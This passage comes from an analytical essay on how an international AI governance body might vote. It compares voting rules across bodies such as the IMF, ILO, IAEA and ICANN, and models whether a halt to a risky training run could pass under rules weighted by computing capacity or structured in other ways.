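Experience with climate assemblies supports these doubts. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies found the 2021 assembly had limited impact on climate governance. It argues that a future assembly needs planned links with several institutions, so that citizens and officials can respond to each other. Officials can ignore the citizens if these links are too weak, or control them if the links are too close. In one Australian case, a citizens' panel on energy was formally part of a parliamentary committee's inquiry. The politicians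 could change their views after reading the panel's recommendations, but the citizens had no chance to respond.

The 2026 assembly tried to build such links by supporting Brazil's effort to give citizens a formal track in the UN climate talks. Its 105 members met online twice a week for seven weeks, according to Democracy Without Borders. In June they shared 22 calls to action with policymakers, scientists and journalists in London (Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*). That was about nine months after the lottery, and at its recent pace the world's AI computing capacity would grow about 2.4-fold in that time.

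Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues more broadly that real democracy involves groups fighting over power and money, and that public deliberation a company can ignore leaves the existing distribution of power in place. An independent assembly under the UN would avoid part of this criticism, which is aimed at company-run consultations, but its independence would not give it any power.

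States could grant that power by treaty. For example, they might agree not to loosen a limit on AI risk without an assembly's approval. This would give citizens a veto without asking them to run inspections. It would also require the United States and China to accept a check that neither controlled, which is more than Scher and colleagues ask of them.

A citizens' assembly would be too slow to handle an emergency. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests that it could set boundaries in advance for officials who have to act quickly, and later review whether they acted legitimately. Under the Scher treaty, for instance, an assembly could define when the Director-General may change a limit for thirty days, and judge afterwards whether an emergency had justified the change.

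So far, campaigners are asking for less. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue, where even governments cannot adopt binding rules.

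## How the cases compare on legitimacy, capture and decisiveness

Eight of the bodies have a long enough record to compare, but WAICO and the UN's AI bodies are too new. Each rating in the table is a judgement, followed by the main evidence for it.

| Body | Legitimacy | Evidence of capture | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | High: employers stayed after losing the vote on the right to strike | Weak: employers wanted looser rules on platform work but got a binding treaty | Medium: that treaty took about three years and binds only states that ratify it |
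| IMF | Medium: China stayed but helped to found a rival lender | Strong: temporary Security Council members got about 30% fewer loan conditions | Split: thirteen days for a crisis loan, over five years for a quota reform |
| ICANN | Medium: its participants rated their confidence in it at 2.54 out of 4 | Moderate: registries and registrars can block policies that would bind them | Low: fourteen years passed between application rounds |
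| Global Fund | Medium: donors supplied about 70% of its estimated need | Weak: the board funded work that the United States reportedly opposed | Medium: the board agreed on priorities in 2026 but had no money for some of them |
| Gavi | Medium: the United States withheld its pledge and lost its seat | Weak: vaccine makers left the committee that took price-sensitive decisions | Fairly high: it cut its headcount by a third when money ran short |
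| IAEA | Fairly high: membership grew from about 144 to about 180 in eighteen years | Moderate: technically advanced states have kept their reserved seats for almost seventy years | Fairly low: it took almost fifteen months to report Iran after finding a violation |
| Intelsat | High: the United States stayed for 28 years after losing its majority | Weak: all users paid the same rate for the same service | High: it covered every continent within five years |
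| Seabed Authority | Medium: it has 172 members, but the United States runs its own permit system | Unclear: two members of a small chamber can save a mining plan that its experts recommend | Low: it has no code for commercial mining after more than thirty years |

The capture ratings are the least certain, because only the IMF's is based on a comparison of many decisions. Most of the others are based on who holds the seats or who lost a particular dispute, and an interest that loses one dispute may still win most of the rest.

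No voting rule has a consistently good or bad record. Among the four bodies that give votes to non-state groups, decisiveness ranges from low at ICANN to fairly high at Gavi. The range is just as wide among the four that governments control. Eight bodies are too few to separate the effect of a voting rule from the effects of a body's task, money, staff and most powerful members. Studies of many organisations can separate these effects better, though they measure less about each organisation.

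### Which organisations choose which rule

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, recorded the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 44% began with majority voting, 35% with unanimity and 18% with weighted votes. The rest had no rule at first. Blake and Payton used a statistical model to estimate how an organisation's subject and founders affected the choice of voting rule.

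| Feature of the organisation | Estimated change in probability |
|---|---|
| Bank or fund | Weighted voting up 76 percentage points |
| Commodity organisation | Weighted voting up 30 points |
| A major power among the founders | Weighted voting up 8 points |
| Security organisation | Unanimity up 48 points |
| Economic organisation other than a bank, fund or commodity body | Unanimity up 36 points |

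Organisations with more founders are also less likely to choose unanimity. An organisation with none of these features has about a 50% chance of choosing unanimity if it has five founders and 25% if it has fifteen. Above forty founders, there is almost no chance of unanimity, and the chance of majority voting exceeds 90%.

Blake and Payton explain these patterns by what founders most need. A bank needs members with money, so it offers them more votes. States want a veto over matters close to their survival, but in a large organisation some member will nearly always object, so they accept majority voting. The IMF fits this explanation well. The IAEA fits it less well because it handles a security problem mostly by simple majority, though it has many members and little power over the nuclear-weapon states.

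The data have some gaps. Blake and Payton recorded only one voting rule for each organisation, the one its main body used for ordinary decisions, so the IMF's three thresholds count as one. They also left out the ILO because it is too old, and ICANN because it is not an intergovernmental organisation.

Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, also link an organisation's design to its size and the range of its work. Members' political systems seem to matter less. Blake and Payton found no significant link between voting rules and how democratic the founders were. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, found a link between members' political systems and an organisation's design, but only in general-purpose organisations, and a body that dealt only with AI would not be one.

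### Hard problems and strict rules

If states choose strict rules for hard problems, organisations with strict rules will look slow even if the rules do no harm. Suppose that 100 organisations handle hard problems and need five years for each decision, while another 100 handle easy problems and need one year, whatever their voting rules. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second require unanimity, the average times are:

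- Organisations that require unanimity: (80 × 5 + 20 × 1) ÷ 100 = 4.2 years
- Other organisations: (20 × 5 + 80 × 1) ÷ 100 = 1.8 years

Unanimity appears to add 2.4 years, yet abolishing it would not save a day.

Founders also choose how much power to give a body, and this can make a loose voting rule look better than it is. The UN General Assembly passes resolutions easily, but Forethought notes that powerful states expected to be outvoted there and made sure its resolutions would not bind them. Western powers accepted equal votes in GATT because it was mainly a forum for negotiation and they could easily leave. Majority voting may have been easy to use in these bodies because members had little to fear from losing.

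Comparing decisions by the same body avoids some of the differences that complicate comparisons between bodies. The IAEA's Board took more than three times as long to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it non-compliant in 2025 as after its 2005 finding. A simple majority was enough to report Iran both times, so politics is a more likely explanation for the difference than the voting rule.

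The comparison between the IMF's quick loans and slow quota reforms is less clear-cut, because the stakes differ as well as the voting threshold. Quota reforms would probably still face some of the delay under a lower threshold.

### Vetoes and the number of decisions

Political scientists have also compared organisations with their own past on a larger scale. They counted the decisions that the main governing bodies of 30 organisations made each year from 1980 to 2011. They also scored how far members had given up their vetoes, with higher scores for majority voting, and checked whether an organisation then made more decisions than its earlier average. Because each organisation is compared only with itself, lasting differences between organisations, such as the difficulty of their subjects, should not distort the result.

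Majority voting was associated with more decisions in the long run. An increase in the score for giving up vetoes from 0.12 (the first quartile) to 0.37 (the third quartile) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the index of output. For scale, after a treaty extended majority voting in the European Union in 2009, its index rose by 0.04 between 2010 and 2011, which amounted to about 120 more decisions.

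This is decent evidence that vetoes slow organisations down, but it is not conclusive. The result is not statistically significant in versions of the model that don't adjust for events affecting all organisations in a given year, or for lasting differences between organisations. Reforms also don't happen at random. Members that have begun to get on better may loosen their voting rules and also agree on more, in which case the new rule explains only part of the improvement.

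Counting decisions also ignores what they achieve. The IMF's 2023 quota increase would count, for example, although it has still not taken effect.

The same researchers examined access for non-state groups, which can mean a right to attend, speak or, occasionally, vote. On average, wider access made no clear difference to output, but its effect depended on the voting rule. Moving from fairly narrow to fairly wide access was associated with a fall of 0.17 in the index where members had kept the most vetoes, and a rise of 0.24 where they had kept the fewest. A likely reason is that outsiders can suggest a good compromise, but one state with a veto can still reject it. Widening access while leaving every veto in place therefore seems a poor choice.

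In *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations*, Vikberg measured both who was allowed to take part and who did, in 15 policy-making bodies across eight organisations between 1975 and 2017. Most of the organisations had two bodies in the data, so he could compare bodies within the same organisation in the same year. This handles the selection problem better than comparing unrelated organisations.

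Vikberg found no general link between participation by non-state groups and output. The link was positive when these groups could take an active part, for example by speaking at meetings, and when fairly few of them did. It was absent or negative when they could only watch or when many took part. Non-state groups bring information that helps governments agree, but governments need time to deal with it, and each new group may add another demand.

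ICANN's long policy process and open working groups are consistent with Vikberg's result, and so is the Global Fund's use of a few active representatives. But speaking at a meeting is different from voting, so the research supports giving a modest number of groups an active role more clearly than it supports giving them votes.

### Staff, money and powerful members

Lall argues in *Beyond Institutional Design* that researchers have paid too much attention to formal rules. He compared 53 organisations using performance ratings by five donor governments and a survey of the organisations' officials. In his view, governments do more damage than disobedient staff, because governments set up an organisation to serve a common purpose and then use it for their own ends. Organisations therefore perform better, he argues, when their staff have real independence.

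Lall traces that independence to alliances with groups outside national governments and to technical work that governments find hard to supervise, so a charter cannot guarantee it.

His best example is a pair of UN food agencies, the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization. Both have almost every state as a member, a mandate to improve food security, about 4,000 full-time staff and an executive body drawn from about a quarter of the members. Yet among 50 organisations that the British and Australian governments assessed, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average rating and the Food and Agriculture Organization the fifth-lowest. Their formal structures are too similar to explain much of that gap.

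Lall also places Gavi among the high performers and the ILO among the low ones. He points out that fewer than 20% of member states ratify most ILO conventions. These ratings warrant some caution because vaccinated children are easier to count than the effects of a labour standard. Donor governments, which hold five of Gavi's votes, may also favour organisations that do what donors want.

Surveys of people inside organisations give similar results. Forethought summarises a survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022), in which about 1,000 delegates to about 50 organisations rated their own organisation. Delegates gave higher ratings for problem-solving to organisations that had independent secretariats or were regional rather than global, and lower ratings to those that required consensus. They also rated organisations higher when members tried to persuade each other instead of just bargaining.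 Forethought doesn't give the sizes of these associations.

The study of 30 organisations seems to contradict this, because it found that delegating more formal authority to international officials was associated with fewer decisions. In the short run, a move from low to fairly high delegation lowered the output index from 1.14 to 1.02. For the International Whaling Commission, that would have meant four resolutions in 1991 instead of six.

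Both findings can be true. Lall measures whether an organisation achieves its goals, not how many resolutions its members pass, and he distinguishes real independence from independence on paper. Governments may also spend time supervising officials they have given formal powers. Lall's evidence is more relevant to a body that has to inspect sites or respond to emergencies, because achieving those goals matters more than the number of resolutions passed.

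The cases help to separate the effect of a voting rule from these other causes.

| Outcome | What the voting rule explains | What explains the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year delay to the IMF's 2010 reform | The 85% threshold made American consent necessary | Congress did not act until 2015 |
| No seabed mining code | Consensus lets any Council member block it | Governments disagree about environmental risks |
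| Fourteen years to settle the ILO's strike dispute | Very little, because a majority could have gone to court earlier | The three groups kept trying to negotiate |
| Fewer services from the Global Fund | Almost nothing, because no vote can compel a donor to pay | Donors gave less |
| Weak results from reporting Iran | The veto at the Security Council, not the IAEA's own rule | War, and rivalry between the major powers |
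| Intelsat's decline after the 1980s | Very little | Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables offered alternatives |

Voting rules have the clearest effect where one member or a small group can block a decision. They explain much less about whether anyone will pay for the decision or obey it.

### What citizens think of non-state participation

Most of the evidence so far comes from insiders. Survey experiments instead compare how ordinary citizens react to different descriptions of an institution. Researchers assign the descriptions at random, which mostly removes the selection problem that affects comparisons of real organisations.

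*Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) reports three such experiments on climate policy. People preferred policy-making that included civil society, and they favoured environmental groups and scientific institutions but not business. Changes in who took part mattered more than existing arrangements. Legitimacy fell when governments excluded groups that had taken part before, and rose when governments added new ones.

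Gampfer (2013), in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, concludes that excluding civil society to streamline negotiations would backfire, at least in democracies. A founder could also infer from the experiments that, if removing a group loses more support than never having included it, a body should be careful about offering seats it may later want to take back. ICANN took that risk when it abolished its elected seats, though few members of the public noticed.

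The experiments give little support for using company votes to win over the public, though the results may depend on the subject. Verhaegen, Ecker-Ehrhardt and Quack write in *The role of nonstate actors for the legitimacy of global governance institutions* that nobody has systematically investigated how far citizens want non-state groups to take part for the sake of legitimacy.

Other experiments suggest that participation is only one of several influences. Dellmuth and Tallberg gave people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States information about seven international organisations. People changed their opinions in response to information about how an organisation makes decisions and about how well it performs. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, which reports another survey experiment, warns against tying legitimacy to any single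 quality.

Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* reports that institutional qualities affected citizens' views of the IMF and the UN Security Council, but not of the UN climate convention, where existing beliefs and cultural conflicts probably matter more. This is hard to reconcile with Bernauer and Gampfer's results, which also concern climate policy. People may respond when a survey describes groups joining or leaving, but care little about a general description of how well an institution works.

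Political values offer another explanation. In *The Missing Link*, Ecker-Ehrhardt, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) surveyed nationally representative samples in Brazil, Germany, Indonesia and the United States, and ran an experiment that varied the political leanings of imaginary organisations. Respondents considered an organisation more legitimate when its leanings were closer to their own. The effect was stronger among people with right-wing, traditional or nationalist values, while people on the left tended to trust international organisations whatever their perceived leanings.

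A fair voting rule may therefore do little to persuade people who think an organisation sides with their opponents. It could still matter to those who have to carry out the organisation's decisions. In a survey experiment with more than 900 officials from 35 organisations, respondents expected fair procedures and enforcement with real penalties to produce more compliance than stronger monitoring. The experiment did not measure whether governments actually complied.

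### Which evidence to trust

The experiments and the cases differ most on the role of business. Citizens in Bernauer and Gampfer's experiments did not favour business involvement, but ICANN gives companies a large role, and the leaders who had an opinion of it rated it well above the IMF. Because those leaders know more about international organisations than most people do, the experiments are a better guide to how the public would react to company votes. The cases are better evidence of whether governments and firms will stay after losing a vote, because survey participants do not have to fund an organisation or obey it.

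Under weighted voting, Blake and Payton expect states with few votes to comply less because they can seldom influence the result, though large members may be able to pressure them to comply. Their data do not test this theoretical argument. The smaller members of Intelsat accepted decisions for decades because they wanted the service, and borrowers put up with the IMF because they need its loans. Both organisations offered something valuable, so neither shows how small states would respond to a weighted body that only imposed restrictions.

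On decisiveness, the study of 30 organisations is the best evidence on whether vetoes reduce the number of decisions, since eight cases could easily be misleading. The cases are better evidence on what happened after a decision, which a count of resolutions cannot show, and on rare emergencies. A yearly average is little help in judging whether a board can act within two weeks, but the IMF's loans to South Korea and Ukraine show that one can.

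The studies of IMF lending are more trustworthy evidence about capture than any single dispute. Researchers could not easily repeat them for a body that decides by consensus, because it may keep no record of what each member wanted.

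## Halting a training run: one decision under different voting rules

Suppose an American company is training a new model, and tests of an early version suggest it could help amateurs attack power grids. The technical staff of an international AI body want the company to halt training while they investigate. The run will finish in twenty days.

Whether the body can order a halt depends on its voting rule. To compare five rules, assume the following:

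- All 193 UN members have joined, and the charter allows the body to order a halt.
- The US government opposes the order. Everyone with a vote uses it, and nobody abstains.
- If the order fails, training continues. If it passes, the United States enforces it.
- Under the weighted rule, the United States has 75% of AI computing capacity, China 15% and everyone else 10%. A simple majority decides.
- The tripartite board has 20 government votes, 10 industry votes and 10 worker votes. An order needs two-thirds of the total, or 27.
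- The two-group board has ten members in each group, like the Global Fund's, and an order needs seven votes in each.

| Rule | Who can pass the order over US opposition | Who can block it | Who has no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, two-thirds needed | Any 129 states | Any 65 states | Companies, workers and civil society |
| Votes weighted by computing capacity | Nobody | The United States alone | The same groups, and states without AI chips |
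| Governments, industry and workers, 2:1:1 | Any 27 votes | Any 14 votes | Users, and workers without a union |
| Two groups that must each agree | Seven members of each group | Any four members of one group | Anyone outside the two groups |
| Consensus between the United States and China | Nobody | Either country | Everyone else |

With one vote per state, the United States would need 64 allies to block the order. It might find them, since 57 states voted against Russia's UN draft on AI in November 2026, though that was a very different proposal. The result could also depend on whether absent members count toward the total. The UN approved its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, nearly all the votes cast but 12 short of two-thirds of all members.

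On the tripartite board, if industry votes against the order and workers vote for it, the order needs the votes of 17 of the 20 governments, so four governments could block it. Industry might split, however, because the company's competitors would gain from a halt. If the charter barred industry from voting on individual companies, the order would need 20 of the remaining 30 votes, and ten governments could pass it with the workers' votes.

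The two-group result depends on who sits in each group. If one group consists of the ten governments with the most computing capacity, the United States needs three allies to block the order. If that group's ten seats instead go to AI companies in proportion to the notable models they built in 2025, American companies get about five and can block the order on their own.

Under both the weighted rule and US–China consensus, the order passes only if the US government agrees. If it does agree, it could try to stop the company under its own laws without an international vote. The vote would still be useful if US agreement depended on a matching halt in China, or on foreign inspectors being able to check both halts.

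Assuming that the United States would enforce an order it opposed is optimistic. Other countries could withhold new chips, but the company already has the chips it needs for the next twenty days. Scher and colleagues suggest building chips that their Executive Council could switch off remotely, but they think current remote-monitoring technology probably has security holes. The Council also works by consensus, so the United States would have to agree before the chips could be switched off.

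### Votes weighted by computing capacity

The shares of 75, 15 and 10 come from Epoch AI's estimate of where the world's AI computing clusters were in May 2025. In this example, "everyone else" votes as a single bloc, which about 190 governments would rarely do.

As at the IMF, a member with more than 15% of the votes can block a decision that needs 85%.

| Votes needed | United States (75%) | China (15%) | Everyone else (10%) |
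|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Can pass or block anything alone | Cannot affect the result | Cannot affect the result |
| At least 85% | Can block, and needs either partner to pass | Cannot block | Cannot block |
| At least 86% | Can block, and needs China to pass | Can block | Cannot block |
| At least 91% | Can block, and needs both partners to pass | Can block | Can block |

China gains a veto when the threshold rises from 85% to 86%, because the United States and the other members together have exactly 85% of the votes. Requiring "more than 85%" instead of "at least 85%" in the charter would also give China a veto.

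Under simple majority, China would have 15% of the votes but no voting power, because its votes could never change a result. Petróczy mentions that Luxembourg was in the same position in the Council of the European Union from 1958 to 1972.

The United States can block a halt to the American training run at every threshold in the table. Higher thresholds do protect other countries from the United States, which under a simple majority could order a Chinese company to stop training while refusing to stop an American one.

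A cap on votes would make more difference. Intelsat limited each governor to 40% of the votes. If the United States had 40% and the other two shared the rest in proportion to their capacity, China would have 36% and everyone else 24%. China and everyone else could then pass the order together by simple majority, but not by two-thirds.

Petróczy also describes a proposal for the IMF that would require both a majority of states and a majority of weighted votes. In an AI body with this rule, the United States would need the support of 96 other states to pass an order, but could still block any order against its own companies.

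### Which computing capacity to count

Epoch AI's newer figures give the United States 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 and China about 10%. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports an American share of 78% for the first half of 2026.

China has a smaller share when computing capacity is counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, while the five largest American owners held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Including smaller American owners would raise the US total further.

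Other estimates give China a larger share. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports a Chinese engineer's figures of 46% for the United States and 21% for China. These figures appear to cover all computing, not only AI. For 2031, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes 15% for China, 5% for Europe and 11% for other countries, which leaves 69% for the United States.

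| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Everyone else | Can the others pass the order by simple majority? | Who can block at 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI clusters by location, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | No | United States |
| AI capacity by location, added since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | No | United States, or everyone else together |
| AI capacity by owner, end of 2025 | At least 71% | 5% | Up to 24% | No | United States, and perhaps everyone else together |
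| Computing in general | 46% | 21% | 33% | Yes, with 54% | Any of the three |
| Assumed AI capacity in 2031 | 69% | 15% | 16% | No | United States, or everyone else together |

The United States keeps its veto under every estimate at an 85% threshold, but a simple majority could halt the run if the body counted all computing. China would therefore have good reason to argue for a broad definition of computing, and the United States for a narrow one.

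The unit of measurement could also decide who has a veto. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. At an 85% threshold, China could block decisions if the body counted chips but not if it counted computing power. Europe 2031 reports that China's share rises from about 5% to about 11% when the same ownership data are measured by the electricity the chips need.

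Smuggling makes China's share more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The ownership figures exclude these smuggled chips. Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, which is therefore about 20 million. Counting the smuggled chips as Chinese would raise China's share from about 5% to about 8%, with a range of 6% to 13%.

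The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because the data are opaque. If votes depended on computing capacity, China could gain votes by declaring hidden data centres, and those declarations might help inspectors. But China would have to admit to smuggling, and every country would have a reason to exaggerate its capacity or build more.

A chip's location and owner don't show who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that companies can rent many of these systems remotely. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing capacity from cloud companies, and Chinese companies rent some of theirs abroad. The Emirati company G42 will build a campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with American companies. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the campus could have the capacity of 20 million H100s by 2030, about as much as the world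 had at the end of 2025. Counting by location would give the votes for that capacity to the United Arab Emirates, while counting by user might give most of them to the United States.

If companies cast their own votes, Google would hold 25% of them, about five times the share of all Chinese companies combined. It could block any decision that needed more than 75% of the votes.

The weights would also go out of date quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of all the capacity ever sold, so year-old weights would not count most of the world's chips. If the United States starts with 72% and receives 78% of the next year's chips, its share rises to (0.4 × 72) + (0.6 × 78), or about 76%. It could then pass decisions alone at a 75% threshold, without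 any vote to change the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent expects the American share of global computing power to reach 80% by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026).

### Stopping first and voting later

A vote may take too long. If the body took thirteen days, as the IMF did for a crisis loan, only a week of the training run would be left to prevent. The IMF also has the advantage of a permanent board and staff who have handled such requests for decades.

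The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the technical body order a pause over "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors," subject to an American or Chinese veto. The company would have to stop while its government decided whether to object, so it could no longer finish training during a slow decision.

A charter could let a halt lapse unless members vote to confirm it within thirty days, or keep it in force until they vote to cancel it. Under the same voting rule, members with enough votes to block a motion could end the halt in the first case and prolong it in the second.

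| Rule | If the halt lapses unless members confirm it | If the halt continues unless members cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, two-thirds | 65 states can end it | 65 states can keep it |
| Computing capacity, simple majority | The United States can end it | The United States can end it |
| Computing capacity, at least 86% | The United States can end it | China can keep it |
| Governments, industry and workers | 14 of 40 votes can end it | 14 of 40 votes can keep it |
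| Two groups of ten | Four members of one group can end it | Four members of one group can keep it |
| US–China consensus | Either country can end it | Either country can keep it |

Under US–China consensus, if a halt lasted until both countries agreed to lift it, China could block an American company's training run indefinitely. The United States would be very unlikely to sign a charter that allowed this. A time limit makes emergency powers easier to accept because it limits the damage from a false alarm or a hostile vote.

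Some of that damage is financial. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would have cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips last four years, a thirty-day halt would waste about $64 million of their value if they sat idle, and less if the company used them for other work. The halt would be worth $64 million if it had at least a one in a thousand chance of preventing a $64 billion accident.

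The US government may worry more about losing time. If the nearest Chinese company is six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a thirty-day halt uses up about a sixth of the American lead unless Chinese companies stop too.

Longer halts cost more, so they should require stronger evidence and wider agreement. For example, the technical head could order a halt of seven days, a simple majority of a standing board could extend it to thirty days, and any further extension could require a two-thirds majority. The charter should also forbid the head from reissuing the order without new evidence, since otherwise the head could keep renewing the halt without the board's approval.

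Letting the order expire also creates a problem, because a government that wants training to resume can delay the vote until the order lapses. Requiring the board to vote before the deadline would help, but members could still vote no because they had not had time to read the evidence. Another objection is that technical staff would be making a political choice about how much risk is acceptable. Members could partly address this by agreeing on the tests and limits beforehand, so that staff decide only whether a model has crossed a limit.

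### Other decisions

A body that can halt training runs also has to make slower decisions, and the people with the best claim to vote sometimes differ between the two kinds of decision.

| Decision | Who might vote | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a risk limit | Governments with leading AI developers and governments without them, in separate groups | A majority of each group to tighten it, two-thirds of each to loosen it |
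| Ordering an inspection | Technical staff, or a minority of governments | No vote unless members want to stop it |
| Sharing benefits | Contributors and recipients, in separate groups | A majority of each group |
| Electing the head | All member governments | Two-thirds, by secret ballot |
| Amending the charter | All member governments | Two-thirds, including the main AI powers |

Risk limits apply to every developer, so members have less opportunity to target a single company, and companies can usefully comment on a draft. A limit should arguably be harder to loosen than to tighten, because one that is too strict is usually easier to correct than one that is too loose. But strict limits also delay useful products, and members could set a limit too low and then be unable to agree on raising it.

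Limits based on computing also weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention could suddenly make a limit too high, which supports their rule letting the Director-General change one for thirty days. For gradual progress, the charter could divide the limit by three each year unless members voted otherwise. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years.

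An inspection costs a company less than a halt and can show that the suspicion was wrong, which supports a low voting threshold for ordering one. But the draft treaty requires consensus on the Executive Council for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, so the United States could block one at the company in this example. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection that a member requests goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

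If inspections are easy to request, countries could use them to spy on each other or harass a rival's companies. Scher and colleagues would limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country and let both the inspected and the requesting government approve the inspectors. Once the Council called for an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to grant access. A government could use its approval of inspectors as another veto, so governments should have to agree on a list of inspectors in advance.

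Sharing benefits might mean dividing revenue or giving poorer countries access to chips and models. Voting by computing capacity would give the countries that most need help almost no say, while equal votes would let recipients divide up other countries' money. Voting in separate groups would protect both sides. Members might also trade benefits for votes. Under equal voting, the United States would need 64 allies to block a halt, and it could offer them chips. The IMF has given temporary members of the UN Security Council lighter loan conditions, which suggests that this is a realistic worry. Agreeing in advance on a formula for sharing benefits would leave members less to trade.

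The head of the body needs enough support to work with rival governments and enough independence to order a halt against one of them. In the draft treaty, the Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once. If consensus also applies to dismissal, neither the United States nor China could remove the Director-General on its own, but either could block a second term. A single, longer term would remove that threat. If election requires a high voting threshold, the charter should also let a deputy serve during a deadlock so that the body can still issue emergency orders.

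Amendments should require the highest voting threshold because they can change all the other rules. A state that joined a body with limited powers can reasonably object if other members later vote to expand those powers. But the IMF's quotas and the IAEA's unfinished enlargement show how a strict amendment rule can preserve an outdated distribution of power. Members could keep technical limits in annexes that are easier to change, and schedule reviews of the voting rule.

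### Deciding which rule applies

If different decisions have different rules, members will argue about which kind of decision they are making. Under the draft treaty, for example, the technical body may pause a "class of training runs" until it considers them safe, with no deadline, but an urgent change to a computing limit lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If the Director-General paused every run above 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the effect would be nearly the same as halving the limit of 10²⁴, but the restriction could last much longer because it was classed as a pause.

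Developers could use labels too. The American company might call its work an update to an existing model, or a safety test that qualifies for an exemption. Labels already affect vetoes at the UN Security Council, where Russia and China could veto only one of two measures on Iran in 2026.

Voting on which category a decision belongs to does not solve the problem. If a simple majority can classify a decision, it can avoid a two-thirds requirement by choosing a different category. If classification needs two-thirds, a minority can insist on the category that gives it a veto. A detailed list in the charter would settle many cases, as Intelsat's list of fourteen kinds of major decision did, but AI companies are likely to develop methods that the list does not mention.

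A small legal panel could rule on the remaining cases within two days. Governments would then compete to choose its members, and a lawyer could still use up two of the twenty days. The charter would have to specify whether training stops while the panel decides.
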